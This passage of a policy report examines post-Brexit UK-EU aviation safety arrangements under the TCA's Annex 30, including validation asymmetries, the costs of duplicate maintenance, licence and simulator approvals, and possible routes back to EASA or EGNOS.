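Under Article 12, the first validation in any product category needs special scrutiny if the authority that approved the design has issued no certificate in that category since 30 September 2004. EASA had taken over design certification a year earlier. The CAA's long record before then, including its work on Concorde, therefore does not count, and the CAA has to show its competence again category by category.

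The 2021 procedures also provide ways to measure EASA's work on each project, including the hours it spends, the size of its team, and the number of subjects it checks itself. These figures would show whether EASA was reducing its checks as it gained experience of the CAA, but the committee's minutes from 2021 to 2024 do not include them.

### Factories and new kinds of aircraft

Recognition is much simpler for production. EASA explains that British factories making parts for EU customers do not need an EASA factory approval and send the parts with a CAA Form 1. Manufacturers send a similar form with new aircraft. However, the product must still match a design that the importing side has approved, so recognition of a factory does not help a firm whose design is waiting for validation.

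Article 21 applies the same test to both sides, but the resulting lists differ. According to the UK CAA's *European Union* page, the UK recognises EU production of airliners, helicopters and gliders, but the list of British products that the EU recognises does not include them. The EU does recognise British production of smaller aeroplanes, engines, propellers, balloons and airships. Both lists include parts for any kind of aircraft, which matters to the UK because its factories build airliner wings but no complete airliners.

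A product category that began after 2020 needs separate recognition. The importing authority may assess how well the other authority oversees production in that category, and it can visit both that authority and the factory. The manufacturer pays for a visit if it has agreed to. If the result is satisfactory, the two authorities can add the category to the list by exchanging letters.

The UK and the EU have discussed recognising each other's approvals of electric air taxis. In 2022 the CAA and EASA agreed to coordinate design certification with production approval, so that neither process would delay the other. The EU warned that such novel aircraft needed a careful approach. By November 2023 the CAA expected that validations could soon begin.

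### Can the CAA earn better terms?

The terms could become more equal. ADS told its members in a briefing, *UK-EU Aviation Safety Agreement*, that EASA might accept more British approvals automatically once the CAA had demonstrated its new capability. Article 29 of Annex 30 provides for the two authorities to build and maintain confidence in each other, but leaves them to work out how. The 2021 procedures had only a placeholder under the heading for this process.

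At its first meeting, the Specialised Committee on Aviation Safety (2021) heard that the authorities had made limited progress because there were relatively few validation projects. The UK said it had met no substantial problems so far.

The following year, the Specialised Committee on Aviation Safety (2022) recorded that EASA and the CAA had agreed to define a method for measuring the growth of the CAA's competence and capacity in design. The minutes do not describe the method. The UK hoped the process would lead to a change in Annex 30. The EU said it supported Article 29 as a way to maintain confidence in work the agreement already covered, but any extension was premature.

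The UK therefore saw measuring the CAA's competence as a way to get automatic acceptance, while the EU saw it mainly as a check that the present arrangement was still safe. Even if the EU's view prevailed, British firms could benefit, because EASA should examine less of each project as its confidence in the CAA rises. But the firms would still have to apply to EASA and wait for a certificate.

In 2023 the authorities said the process was going well. According to the Specialised Committee on Aviation Safety (2023), the CAA's design resources had increased while its activity had stayed fairly stable, and practical work with EASA had produced only minor problems. More staff should improve the CAA's capacity, but EASA still had little new work to judge it by.

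The asymmetry was on the agenda again in 2024, when the Specialised Committee on Aviation Safety (2024) noted "the need to develop confidence building mechanism" under the procedures. This was two years after the agreement to define a method. There were still few validation projects, which the authorities attributed to low demand from industry. The committee also recognised that it would have to approve any change to the treaty terms. EASA and the CAA therefore could not remove the asymmetry by revising their procedures in October 2026.

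The minutes of the November 2025 meeting, in the European Commission's *Fifth meeting of the Specialised Committee on Aviation Safety* (2026), record that EASA welcomed CAA experts in its working groups where there was a strong case for including them. Their participation and the continuing similarity of UK and EU rules may help to maintain confidence, but neither shows how well the CAA certifies a difficult design.

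### Why low demand slows the process

EASA learns about the CAA's judgement mainly by seeing how the CAA handles real projects. A regulator's staff list and manuals can show whether it has engineers and sound procedures, but not whether those engineers will notice a bad assumption in a manufacturer's calculations.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how little a few projects can prove. Suppose the chance that the CAA makes a serious error in a project is *p*, and that EASA would always find it. If projects are independent, the chance of finding no errors in *n* projects is:

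(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A good record on five projects is much weaker evidence than one on 50. An error rate as high as 45% would still produce a clean record on five projects one time in 20, while over 50 projects a rate of about 6% would give the same chance. These numbers are only illustrative, because the committee has not published a count of projects, and EASA learns more from a file than whether it contains an error.

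The mix of projects also matters. Ten successful balloon projects would be little evidence of the CAA's ability to assess changes to an airliner, which is why Article 12 treats each product category separately.

Low demand has several possible causes, none of which reflects badly on the CAA. Much of a design firm's everyday work consists of minor changes and repairs, which do not go to EASA for validation, and approvals from before 2021 are still valid. The UK also designs few complete aircraft, and in 2021 the industry was only beginning to recover from the pandemic.

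The asymmetry may also reduce demand for CAA approvals. A company with design offices in both the UK and the EU can have a non-significant change approved by EASA and use it in both markets. If it goes to the CAA first, it needs EASA validation to reach EU customers. Companies that can choose therefore have a reason to start with EASA, which leaves the CAA with fewer projects on which to demonstrate its competence. Small British firms without an EU office do not have this choice, and the minutes do not show how often companies that do have it go to EASA first.

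The two authorities could gather evidence in other ways. EASA could observe the CAA's work on projects only for the British market, or the two could compare their decisions on a sample of old cases. The procedures also allow them to share the work on a new design, which would let EASA's engineers see the CAA's methods directly. All of this takes specialists' time, and both authorities reported difficulty recruiting in 2024.

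Even strong evidence might not be enough to change the treaty. EU design firms already have automatic acceptance in the UK for most of what they need, so the EU has little commercial reason to give British firms the same. In 2024 the EU told the committee that it had no safety concerns about the current arrangements, which reflects well on cooperation with the CAA but is also an argument for leaving the terms unchanged.

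### What Annex 30 leaves out

Article 445 of the TCA allows cooperation in several other fields, but the two sides have not agreed annexes for them. The EU has so far declined to start negotiations on any, and the main gaps are these:

- **Maintenance approvals.** A UK repair firm needs an EASA approval for foreign organisations to serve customers in the EU, even if the CAA has already inspected the same hangar. EU firms that work on UK-registered aircraft need the CAA's approval. Many firms therefore answer to both regulators.
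- **Personnel licences.** The UK stopped relying on EASA licences at the end of 2022, so pilots and engineers from the EU need CAA approval to fly or maintain UK-registered aircraft. A UK licence gives no automatic right to do the same work on an EU-registered aircraft.
- **Simulators.** Regulators approve the devices that airlines use to train and test crews. Annex 30 does not make one side's approval valid on the other, although the machine may be identical.
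- **Air traffic management.** Controllers in one country sometimes handle traffic in another's airspace, an arrangement that affects the UK's borders with France, Ireland and the Netherlands. In 2024 the committee agreed that EASA and the CAA should meet regularly about audits, incidents and differences in their rules, but neither has to accept the other's certificates.

Annex 30 also leaves some doubt about permits to fly, which allow an aircraft without a normal airworthiness certificate to fly for purposes such as testing or reaching a repair base. In 2021 the CAA and EASA saw benefits in recognising each other's permits, but by 2022 EASA had pointed to legal complications.

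## What has separate regulation cost airlines, repair firms, pilots and engineers?

Because the TCA does not cover maintenance or licences, people and firms that work on both UK- and EU-registered aircraft now need two sets of approvals. The fees are minor for a large airline, but a medium-sized repair firm can pay more than €65,000 a year for its second approval. A British pilot who wants to fly EU-registered aircraft has to convert to an EASA licence. The most widely reported cost, flying aircraft to the United States for repairs, comes from one cargo airline with two aircraft.

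### Two licences for the same job

Under the Chicago Convention, pilots need a licence that the aircraft's state of registry has issued or accepted. When the UK was in EASA, a British licence was valid for a Spanish-registered airliner. Since 1 January 2021, a pilot with only a British licence has been able to fly a British-registered aircraft to Madrid but not a Spanish-registered one. The same change affected the licensed engineers who certify aircraft as fit to fly after maintenance.

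About 8,000 people transferred out of the British system as the UK's membership ended, according to FlightGlobal. Under the common rules a pilot could hold only one licence, so anyone who moved theirs to Ireland or Austria gave up the British one. A CAA manager described a "massive bow wave" of applications in the last months of 2020.

After the separation, a person could hold both a UK and an EASA licence. The UK accepted EASA licences until the end of 2022, and until then the CAA offered their holders a simplified way to get a UK licence. They received full credit for their EASA licence and did not have to show recent flying experience, but they needed a UK medical certificate. The CAA had to check each licence with the authority that had issued it, so it did not promise to process applications that arrived after 1 September 2022 by the deadline.

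Since January 2023, pilots with only an EU licence have had to complete a full conversion, including exams, to get a British one. British pilots have had to convert to EU licences since 2021. The theory exams for an airline transport pilot licence cover 13 subjects. Kapadia explained in *The Post-Brexit Divide in Aviation* that candidates for an EASA licence must take all their exams under one EASA authority, so they cannot combine British passes with Irish ones.

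Keeping both licences also takes time and money every year. A medical certificate from a British examiner counts for an EU licence only if the examiner also has EU approval, and airline pilots have to renew theirs at least once a year. A British flight examiner also needs EU recognition to carry out the regular checks for an EU licence. The Civil Aviation Authority charges separately for licences, ground exams and flight tests, but for a working pilot the time spent studying may be a greater burden than the fees.

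It is unclear how many people now hold only one licence. By May 2022 the CAA had issued up to 2,500 British licences to holders of EASA ones and was processing another 1,000, mostly for professional pilots. Its much higher total for the whole year may include people qualifying for the first time, so neither figure shows how many of the 8,000 who left the British system still have no British licence.

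The change probably hurts new entrants most. An experienced captain could transfer in 2020 and regain a British licence in 2022 without repeating the exams, but someone who qualified in Britain in 2023 could do neither.

### What a second repair approval costs

A British firm that repairs both UK-registered and Irish-registered Airbuses needs the CAA's approval for the first and EASA's for the second. Each authority has to approve the firm's procedures and check its premises, tools, staff and records. The two sets of rules are so similar that much of the second audit repeats the first.

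The table shows what these approvals would cost a British airliner maintenance firm with 80 staff at one site. The EASA figures are from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2347* (2025), which sets the agency's fees from 1 January 2026. The CAA figures are for 2024/25, assuming the firm's approved work is worth more than £2.25 million a year.

| | CAA approval | EASA approval | EASA's fee where a bilateral agreement covers maintenance |
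|---|---|---|---|
| To start | £17,739 | €84,780 | €1,260 |
| Each year | £17,739 | €65,620 | €1,260 |

The firm's annual EASA fee is €42,820 for having between 50 and 99 staff, plus €22,800 for permission to work on large aeroplanes. CAA charges have risen since 2024/25. For 2026/27 they went up by 4.1% for inflation and by a further 0.6% to 3.0% depending on the sector, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Statutory Charges FY2026/27* (2026), so the firm probably now pays the CAA a little under £20,000 a year. At an assumed exchange rate of €1.15 to the pound, the EASA approval costs about three times as much as the CAA approval.

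EASA also charges firms outside the EU for its inspectors' travel, including their travelling time at €347 an hour, and deducts the average cost of a trip within the EU. Neither fee schedule shows what a firm spends preparing for audits and keeping two sets of procedures up to date.

Small firms pay more per employee in annual EASA fees. A firm with 80 staff pays about €820 per employee, compared with about €134 for one with 1,000 staff doing the same kind of work.

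The last column of the table shows what the lack of a maintenance annex costs in EASA fees. Where the EU's agreement with another country covers repair firms, EASA accepts the local regulator's approval for a small fee. The British firm would pay EASA €64,360 a year less on those terms, though the CAA might charge it for any extra checks the agreement required.

At 2024/25 rates, an EU firm that wants to work on UK-registered aircraft pays the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) £17,739 to apply, and then between £4,435 and £17,739 a year for its main site, depending on the value of its UK-approved work. The CAA can charge more if its investigation costs more. Some EU firms have decided to pay, including the French company Tarmac Aerosave, which has a CAA certificate for its site near Lourdes.

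For the first two years of separate regulation, EU repair firms could serve UK-registered aircraft with their existing EASA approval, while British firms needed a new approval to serve EU-registered aircraft. In spring 2021, ADS said British firms were still struggling to get that approval, and its policy director warned of "a real risk that work just moves to the EU27" (Air Freight News). He did not say how much work, if any, had moved.

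### The flights to America for repairs

The Telegraph's *British airlines forced to fly planes to US for repairs* has a plural in its headline but names only one airline. One Air, a cargo carrier based at East Midlands Airport, has two Boeing 747s. It gave the newspaper these comparisons:

| Check | In Germany | In the US |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, every three months | One week, about £164,000 | Two weeks, £203,000 |
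| Detailed, every two years | 27 days, £1.25 million | 41 days, £1.7 million |

The London Economic (2024), which picked up the story that August after it had appeared in The Guardian, quoted Chris Hope of One Air as saying that two services had gone to the US in seven months, each costing nearly $500,000 extra. Moores, in *British Carrier One Air Bemoans Lack Of Access To European 747 Shops*, gave $500,000 as the total cost of a visit, including the flights there and back. The Telegraph's prices show a detailed check costing £450,000 more in the US than in Germany, which supports Hope's account that the $500,000 was an extra cost.

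Hope also made the case himself in *Brexit has left the UK aviation sector up in the air* (City A.M., 2025), adding Brazil as another destination, so all these accounts come from the same company. Airlines UK told The Telegraph that the industry had felt the effects of the trade deal and called for mutual recognition of pilot and engineer licences, but the newspaper did not quote it saying that other airlines sent aircraft to America.

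One Air goes to the US for maintenance because the UK's agreement with the FAA covers American repair firms. It could use a German workshop that had UK approval, but The Telegraph reported that EU firms were unlikely to apply because of the cost and paperwork. The CAA's fees alone do not explain their reluctance. With two aircraft, One Air needs an average of one detailed check a year, which would be worth £1.25 million to a German workshop. At 2024/25 rates, the workshop would pay £17,739 to apply and £8,869 a year for that amount of work, unless the CAA's investigation cost more. A shortage of hangar space or the trouble of maintaining a second approval for one customer may be a bigger obstacle.

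Rules on parts add to the cost. The UK accepts new parts from EU factories, but a used part that an EU workshop has overhauled needs a release from a firm with UK approval. Hope said One Air's components came from the US for this reason.

One Air's problem is probably unusual, because relatively few workshops do heavy maintenance on 747s. An airline with Airbus A320s or Boeing 737s has a much wider choice, including British workshops and EU firms with UK approval.

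### Why airlines run separate fleets

EasyJet, Ryanair and Wizz Air have separate British and EU operations with aircraft on different registers, mainly because the UK left the EU's aviation market. That would have happened even if the UK had stayed in EASA. A British airline can fly from London to Madrid, but an airline needs an EU operating licence to fly from Madrid to Rome. To hold one, it must be majority-owned and effectively controlled by EU states or their nationals.

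Separate safety regulation makes the split more expensive. A pilot with only a British licence cannot stand in for a sick colleague on the group's EU-registered aircraft, so the group may need more reserve crews. Moving aircraft between sister airlines is also harder. According to EASA, an EU airline can lease a UK-registered aircraft without crew for at most seven months in any twelve. The airline needs approval in advance and must show that no aircraft registered in an EASA state would meet its need. A group can therefore move a British aircraft to its EU airline for the summer, but must re-register the aircraft to keep it there all year.

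An aircraft moving from the UK register to an EU one now needs an export certificate of airworthiness, which it did not need when the UK was in EASA. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright warned that this would add to the work of returning leased aircraft. Leasing companies often want an aircraft back in a condition that suits the next customer, but a British airline can no longer be sure years in advance that a UK-registered aircraft will meet EASA's rules when the lease ends.

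EU airlines also now find it harder to hire British aircraft with their crews. They must show that the British operator meets equivalent safety standards and that they need the aircraft for seasonal or exceptional reasons. In the other direction, Thackray (2022), in *British airlines borrowing EU planes to get around Brexit rules*, reported that some British airlines were hiring aircraft from Spain, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania that summer. British Airways, for example, used an Iberia aircraft and crew, which avoided the difficulty of recruiting EU staff under the new rules.

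The permits themselves are cheap. A British airline with more than 40 aircraft in EASA's heavy category pays the agency €6,000 for authorisation to fly to the EU and €12,000 a year for monitoring. An operator with up to five light aircraft pays €750 for authorisation and €1,500 a year for monitoring.

Jota Aviation, a British charter airline, said in its accounts that it had lost a cargo contract because of Brexit, and it later grounded its fleet (The Loadstar). The contract may have depended on the right to fly particular routes, which EASA does not control, so safety rules may not have caused its loss.

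### Manufacturers and training schools

Manufacturers' main difficulty is EASA's validation of British designs. EASA normally charges a flat fee of €18,340 for a standard supplemental type certificate on an aircraft the size of an Airbus A320, though it can adjust this when it relies on another authority's work.

Some British design firms may now pay less for their organisation approvals because they pay the CAA instead of EASA. EASA's 2026 annual fees for a design organisation with 50 to 399 staff range from €44,120 to €119,780. The CAA's annual charges in 2024/25 ranged from £5,681 to £11,363, but it could bill extra hours at £258 each, up to a limit of £152,934. A firm with little new work probably pays less than before, but one with a difficult project may not.

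British manufacturers of separately approved equipment pay another recurring charge. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Continued airworthiness charges for UK TSO authorisation holders* (2026) announced invoices for 2026/27 covering every authorisation on its equipment register.

Flying schools can no longer prepare students for both licences under one approval. A British school needs EASA's approval to train for an EASA licence, and a Spanish school needs the CAA's approval to train for a British one. EASA's fees depend on a school's size and range of courses. Schools in the lowest group pay €34,100 to start and €10,100 a year, while those in the highest pay €210,800 to start and €203,800 a year. According to Flight Training News, the CAA charged about £15,000 to £19,000 to start an integrated airline pilot course in 2024/25, and its annual charges were about 15% to 20% lower.

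A simulator used to train both British and EU crews also needs two approvals. EASA normally charges €12,820 a year to monitor a full flight simulator, but €3,930 for an aeroplane simulator in a country whose agreement with the EU covers such devices. A similar agreement with the UK would save €8,890 a year for each aeroplane simulator charged at the standard rate.

In 2022 many foreign schools were applying for UK approval, which the CAA saw as a sign of confidence in the British training market. But some may have been paying for it only to keep existing customers.

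### What the EU lost

The clearest losses on the EU side are in maintenance and jobs. German workshops lost One Air's business, EU pilots and engineers lost automatic access to jobs on UK-registered aircraft, and EU repair firms and training schools must pay for a second approval to serve British customers.

EASA lost some fees but no longer had to do the work they paid for. It charges €168,610 a year to oversee a large jet engine type designed in the EU and €45,120 for one designed elsewhere. At current rates, EASA would therefore lose about €123,000 a year in fees for each engine type that came under the CAA's oversight. However, Airbus and Rolls-Royce moved design-approval functions from Britain to the Continent, so EASA probably kept some of this income.

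EASA also gained customers, because British repair firms, schools and simulator operators that used to deal only with the CAA now pay the agency directly. EU licensing authorities gained many of the people who transferred in 2020. The agency's largest loss may be in recruitment, since British citizens can no longer normally apply for its jobs unless they have another qualifying nationality. This loss will grow as its current British specialists retire.

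### How large is the total?

Much of the visible spending was one-off. Airlines set up new companies and moved aircraft between registers, thousands of people changed licences, and firms prepared for their first audits by a second regulator. Most of this was over by early 2023. The annual fees, second audits, extra medicals and less flexible use of crews and aircraft will continue as long as the two systems stay separate.

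The number of British repair firms with foreign customers gives a rough idea of the recurring fees. In 2017, 170 UK repair stations held American licences. If all of them now pay EASA, the total is about €3.8 million a year at the rate for a component workshop with 10 to 49 staff and one technical rating, or about €11.2 million at the rate for the airliner repair firm with 80 staff. The true figure depends on how many firms have EASA approval and how large they are.

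The total cost is probably in the tens of millions of pounds a year, including the fees for schools, simulators and design validation, and the part of the CAA's growth that came from taking over EASA's work. Some of it replaces what British design firms used to pay EASA. The effect on fares is small. The CAA plans to collect £163 million in statutory charges in 2026/27 for all its work, which it estimates at less than 50p per passenger flight.

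Lost business could cost more than the fees, but it is much harder to measure. A repair firm that turns down EU customers because of the €65,620 fee pays nothing to EASA, so it does not appear in any total of fees. A pilot who does not apply for a job abroad is also missing from those totals.

The pandemic makes comparisons over time unreliable, because air traffic collapsed just before the UK left EASA and recovered while firms were adjusting. In summer 2022, the aviation lawyer Simon Phippard blamed that year's airport delays on the loss of skilled staff during the pandemic, not licensing (AIN's *UK Aviation Industry Unhappy at Loss of EASA Membership*). The head of the business aviation trade body expected the end of licence recognition to worsen existing shortages. Both may have been right, since the UK still accepted EASA licences that summer. Engineers and pilots are also scarce worldwide,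 so a British airline's recruitment problems are not in themselves evidence of a Brexit effect.

No published study of these costs appears to use a credible comparison group. Swiss repair firms could serve as one, because Switzerland is outside the EU but still in EASA. If, for example, British firms' income from EU customers had fallen by 20% and Swiss firms' by 12%, the eight-percentage-point difference would be a first estimate of the effect of leaving EASA. That estimate would also include the effect of new customs checks on parts, which began for the UK at the same time.

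British factories would make a useful second comparison, because they face the same customs checks as British repair firms but the EU still recognises their approvals. But the pandemic affected the two differently, because repair work depends on how much aircraft fly, while factory work depends on how many aircraft airlines order. Researchers could start by counting the British repair firms that gained, kept or gave up EASA approval each year since 2021, which is practical because EASA knows which firms hold its approvals.

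## Could the UK rejoin, or regain part of what it lost?

The UK could return to EASA under Article 129 if the EU agreed, but in early December 2026 neither side was proposing it. The British government has the smaller aim of getting the EU to recognise UK repair firms, licences and simulators. This would remove many of the second approvals that firms and pilots now pay for. The EU refused a maintenance annex in the 2020 trade talks and is not known to have agreed to any new aviation annex since. In November 2026, however, it concluded agreements on food and carbon trading under which the UK will follow EU rules as they change. Those agreements are the best guide to what the EU might accept in aviation.

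### The requests since 2022

In November 2022 British officials asked the Specialised Committee on Aviation Safety for two annexes, one on maintenance and one on air traffic management. They argued that a maintenance annex would be easy to agree because both regulators were mature and there were many precedents, including the UK's own agreements with other aircraft-making countries. According to the committee's minutes, the EU replied that it had no interest in the idea and no mandate to discuss it. When the UK asked what would have to change, the EU said only that any discussion depended on the wider relationship.

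A year later, relations had improved, and the two sides had agreed the Windsor Framework, which settled much of their dispute over trade rules for Northern Ireland. The UK asked what more the EU wanted, and the EU replied that it understood the British proposal well but that the annex was not in its interest. British officials then suggested lower-level talks on streamlining approvals. The EU also refused these talks, because it saw maintenance as a "political and not technical matter", according to the Specialised Committee on Aviation Safety.

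In 2024 the EU conceded that closer cooperation might be more efficient, but it still saw no need to widen the agreement and had no mandate to do so. In November 2025 the UK returned with a longer list of proposals, which added personnel licences and flight simulators. According to its published minutes, the Commission "noted" the proposals and mentioned the need for agreement with member states. This wording was milder than the conclusions of the three previous meetings, which had all recorded a rejection. The change may mean little, because the meeting came six months after a summit at which both sides had promised closer relations.

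The UK has made more progress on air traffic management. In 2022 the EU refused to set up a working group or even let the two regulators appoint contact people, calling the UK's difficulties an unavoidable consequence of Brexit. In 2023 it agreed to listen to concrete proposals if EASA and the CAA wrote them together and the proposals stayed within the existing treaty. This led to the regular meetings that the committee approved in 2024. By late 2025 the two regulators found their exchanges constructive but slower than they had hoped. The UK succeeded here by asking for less, since the meetings needed no new annex and gave neither side a right to recognition.

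The UK government's *Specialised Committee on Aviation Safety* page lists a further meeting for 23 November 2026, three days after that year's EU-UK summit. No outcome appeared to be public by early December. This is not unusual. The aviation minister, Keir Mather, explained in Parallel Parliament's *Aviation* (2025) that the government publishes results only after both sides have agreed the minutes. The previous year's minutes took 11 weeks to appear, and a similar delay would mean publication in February 2027.

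### Why the EU has refused

The EU has been open about putting its own interests first. When an EU airline chooses a repair firm, the present rules favour an Irish or Spanish one over a British one, but some EU workshops have lost British customers because of the rules. Neither side has published an estimate of the overall effect, so it is hard to check the EU's judgement that the rules serve its interests.

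A broader objection is that a country outside the EU should not have the benefits of membership without its duties. After the November 2026 summit, António Costa, president of the European Council, said the EU was open to the closest possible relationship. He also pointed to the obligations of membership, including free movement of goods, services, people and capital, according to The Straits Times' *UK and EU strike deals on trade and travel*. The objection is weak against a maintenance annex, because countries with none of these obligations have agreements with the EU that cover repair firms. It is stronger against giving the UK a place in EASA, since all four EFTA participants accept free movement.

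The EU also sees no safety reason for closer cooperation. At the 2024 meeting, the UK argued that a number of organisations answer to both the CAA and EASA, and that closer cooperation would be more efficient and improve safety. The EU responded that the current arrangements met international standards and kept people safe, according to the Specialised Committee on Aviation Safety.

The UK's argument about cost is stronger than its argument about safety. It did not explain how a second audit reduces safety, and a second inspector may notice something the first one missed. But at the same meeting, both authorities reported trouble recruiting, and an inspector who repeats another authority's audit has less time for riskier firms.

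### What the British government wants now

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. He kept Heidi Alexander as transport secretary, as Eastern Eye's *Burnham keeps Mahmood and Nandy as Narayan joins cabinet* reported. LabourList's *Latest ministerial appointments* (2026) shows that Mather also stayed at the department.

On 5 June, when Starmer was still prime minister, Mather said in a written answer that the government was "continuing to seek expansions" to the aviation safety part of the TCA to cover pilot licences (UK Parliament, 2026). The new government does not appear to have changed this position or asked to rejoin EASA.

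Burnham has been more willing than Starmer to discuss rejoining the EU itself. He says all options should be open, but he told the House of Commons in late November that rejoining would require another referendum. The Business Times' *Burnham’s Europe plan still taking shape as Brexit rivals circle* reports that this surprised some of his ministers. He has also said that Labour's manifesto rules out the single market, the customs union and free movement during this parliament. Report's *UK-EU* (2026) says he is ready to begin a year-long discussion of long-term options with European partners, but would leave the larger decisions to the next parliament. EASA could come up in that discussion.

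A petition on Parliament's website asks the government to apply to rejoin EASA and to secure a reciprocal licensing agreement. It closes on 9 January 2027, according to AFM's *UK Parliament Petition Calls for Rejoining EASA and Reciprocal Licensing Agreement* (2026). The government must respond at 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers a debate at 100,000. No response appeared to be public by early December. LBC's *Could the UK ever rejoin the EU?* reported that the government, answering a separate petition, said the UK would not rejoin the EU, but that reply did not settle the question of EASA.

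### Three possible routes

| | Participation under Article 129 | New TCA annexes | UK accepts EASA approvals on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal route | A treaty between the UK and the EU | A joint decision under the TCA | A change to UK regulations |
| Main obligations | Apply all EU aviation safety law as it changes, accept the EU court's authority over EASA's decisions and contribute to the budget | Meet the conditions of each annex, probably including extra checks and audits | None to the EU, but the UK stays responsible for aircraft on its register |
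| Likely gain | One set of certificates and approvals for the UK and all EASA states | No full second approval for repair firms, simulators or licence holders, depending on the annex | More workshops, pilots and engineers for British airlines |
| Main obstacle | Neither side is proposing it, and the EU may insist on free movement | The EU has had no mandate to negotiate | British firms and pilots would get nothing in return |

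**Participation under Article 129** would remove the most duplication but also require the most of the UK. The UK would have to bring its rules back into line with the EU's in every field the Basic Regulation covers, including drones. The CAA would hand certification of new designs back to EASA. British experts would have the right to join EASA's working groups, which they can now do only where EASA sees a strong case, but the UK would have no vote.

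The Swiss formula gives an idea of the price. Suppose that fees left €50 million of EASA's budget uncovered and that the UK paid 15% of the total that all the participating countries contribute to ICAO. With five associated states and 27 EU members, the UK would owe:

€50m × 0.2% + €50m × (1 − 32 × 0.2%) × 15% ≈ €7.1m a year

Both inputs are assumptions, but a bill of this size would be small compared with the CAA's annual revenue of more than £220 million. British firms would also pay EASA fees for its work on their designs.

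**New annexes** would restore part of the old arrangement without requiring the UK to adopt EU law as a whole. At EASA's 2026 rates, a maintenance annex could save a British repair firm with 80 staff about €64,000 a year, and a simulator annex could save about €8,900 a year on each full flight simulator for aeroplanes. The UK could pursue one field at a time, and has put most effort into maintenance, where it has many foreign agreements to copy.

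Distant countries keep their own aviation law under recognition agreements with the EU. The EU might ask more of the UK, because British repair firms compete for the same customers as firms in France or Ireland. In return for recognition, it could demand dynamic alignment, which would require the UK to update its rules as EU rules change.

**Unilateral acceptance** is the only route that needs no EU consent. The UK accepted EASA licences and approvals on its own authority until the end of 2022. According to the 2022 minutes, it had by then also changed its regulations to accept factories outside the EU that EASA oversees. It could now do the same for repair firms, pilots and engineers. A German workshop with room for One Air's Boeing 747s could then service them without applying to the CAA.

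Ministers have not always distinguished what the UK can do alone from what needs the EU's agreement. In November 2025 Mather said that both mutual recognition and simplified conversion of pilot licences would require a wider TCA, according to Parallel Parliament. That is true for British pilots who want EU licences, but the UK ran its own simplified conversion for EASA licence holders until 2022 and could bring it back. That would meet one of the petition's aims, to help British pilots with EASA licences get UK ones.

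British repair firms would have good reason to object to unilateral acceptance of EU workshops, because they would face more competition at home while still paying for EASA approval to work on EU aircraft. The UK would also give up a concession it could offer in negotiations. It might limit the damage by accepting EU workshops only for aircraft that few British firms can service, or only for a fixed period.

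Legal changes may also be delayed. In March 2026 a peer asked in the Lords how ministers would amend inherited EU aviation safety law after June. Lord Hendy, a transport minister, acknowledged a "powers gap" but was confident that it would not affect safety, according to Parallel Parliament. Changes to the regulations on licences or repair firms might therefore have to wait for the bill that would let the CAA make safety rules.

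### What the food and carbon agreements suggest

Outside aviation, the British government has now given way on two of the three conditions that led the Commission's Brexit team to rule out UK participation in EASA in 2018. It has agreed to follow EU rules on food and carbon trading, and has accepted a role for the EU court, at least on food.

Under the food and plant health agreement concluded at the November 2026 summit, the UK will change its rules when the EU changes the corresponding ones. It will have an early say in new legislation but no vote, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-UK trade agreement welcomed by European retail group*. *UK–EU Relations*, a note by the consultancy Edelman Global Advisory on the outline agreed in May 2025, says an arbitration panel will oversee the arrangement and the EU court has ultimate jurisdiction. The final text may differ in detail. After the summit,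 Edwicker (2026) noted in *FAQ*, a summary for the campaign group Best for Britain, that the two sides had yet to publish the full legal texts.

The carbon agreement will link the British and EU markets for emissions allowances from 1 January 2028. The markets will stay separate, but the UK will keep its rules in line with the EU's and help shape new policies before the EU adopts them (CAPA, *EU and UK finalise negotiations to link emissions trading systems*, 2026).

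These terms resemble the ones on which Norway and Switzerland take part in EASA. A British government that accepts them for food and carbon allowances could hardly reject them for aircraft on principle. The EU has shown that it will open parts of its market to the UK one sector at a time, an approach its leaders dismissed as "cherry picking" in 2018. Neither agreement settles whether the EU would require free movement for a place in EASA. If the EU did, Labour's manifesto would rule out participation until after the next general election.

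In return, the EU got opportunities it had wanted for young Europeans in Britain. The summit produced a scheme that lets 100,000 young people from each side live and work in the other's territory. CER's *EU-UK relations*, a think-tank paper, reported in February 2026 that the EU opposed any annual cap. EU diplomats told Reuters (*Britain, EU clinch food and youth deals*) that the UK had proposed 50,000 places, so both sides gave ground. On cars, Reuters reported that the EU would include British products in its "Made in Europe" rules only if the UK aligned with its policies restricting imports of Chinese electric vehicles.

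Aviation safety is a small matter by comparison. The government estimates that the food agreement could add up to £5.1 billion a year to the economy by 2040, and the carbon link up to £3.8 billion (UK government's *'Costs cut': Prime Minister secures deal with EU to cut costs*). Duplicate aviation approvals probably cost tens of millions of pounds a year. Neither side has much reason to hold a summit over aviation safety alone, but it might be easy to add to a larger package.

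The leaders left room for an aviation agreement. In the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026), they concluded their review of the TCA by saying that it "functions effectively" but that certain barriers needed further work. An aviation agreement would still be slow to take effect. The food and carbon deals will apply from 2028, more than two and a half years after the May 2025 summit agreed their outlines. If the two sides began negotiating on aviation in January 2027 and took as long, the agreement would take effect in the second half of 2029.

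### The EGNOS review

The UK is also considering a return to the European Geostationary Navigation Overlay Service (EGNOS), which makes GPS signals more accurate and reliable. It lets aircraft follow a precise descent path to a runway that has no expensive ground equipment, which is especially useful at small airports in bad weather.

The EGNOS signal still reaches the UK, and many British aircraft can receive it. After Brexit, the UK lost the legal indemnity that pilots and airports needed in order to rely on it. FLYER's *UK Government to review return to EGNOS* quotes Jonathan Hinkles, the head of the airline Skybus, as saying that weather cancellations on island routes have trebled since the UK left. Skybus flies to the Isles of Scilly and would benefit from a return. Hinkles did not separate the loss of EGNOS from other causes, such as worse weather.

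In November 2025 the government was working on a business case for a future satellite system of this kind, according to Parallel Parliament's *EGNOS* (2025). It later promised a full review of rejoining EGNOS, with a decision before the end of 2026. In March 2026 Mather told MPs that his department was studying how a return would work in practice and what it would cost industry and taxpayers (Westminster Brief's *European Geostationary Navigation Overlay Service* (2026)). The government did not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

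The review shows that ministers will consider paying to rejoin an EU aviation programme. The British government is conducting it alone, so it reveals little about the EU's attitude. Rejoining EGNOS should also be easier to negotiate than rejoining EASA. FLYER reports that a return to EGNOS would need a political agreement and a financial contribution, and mentions no duty to adopt EU safety law.

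### Does the rebuilt CAA help or weaken the case for returning?

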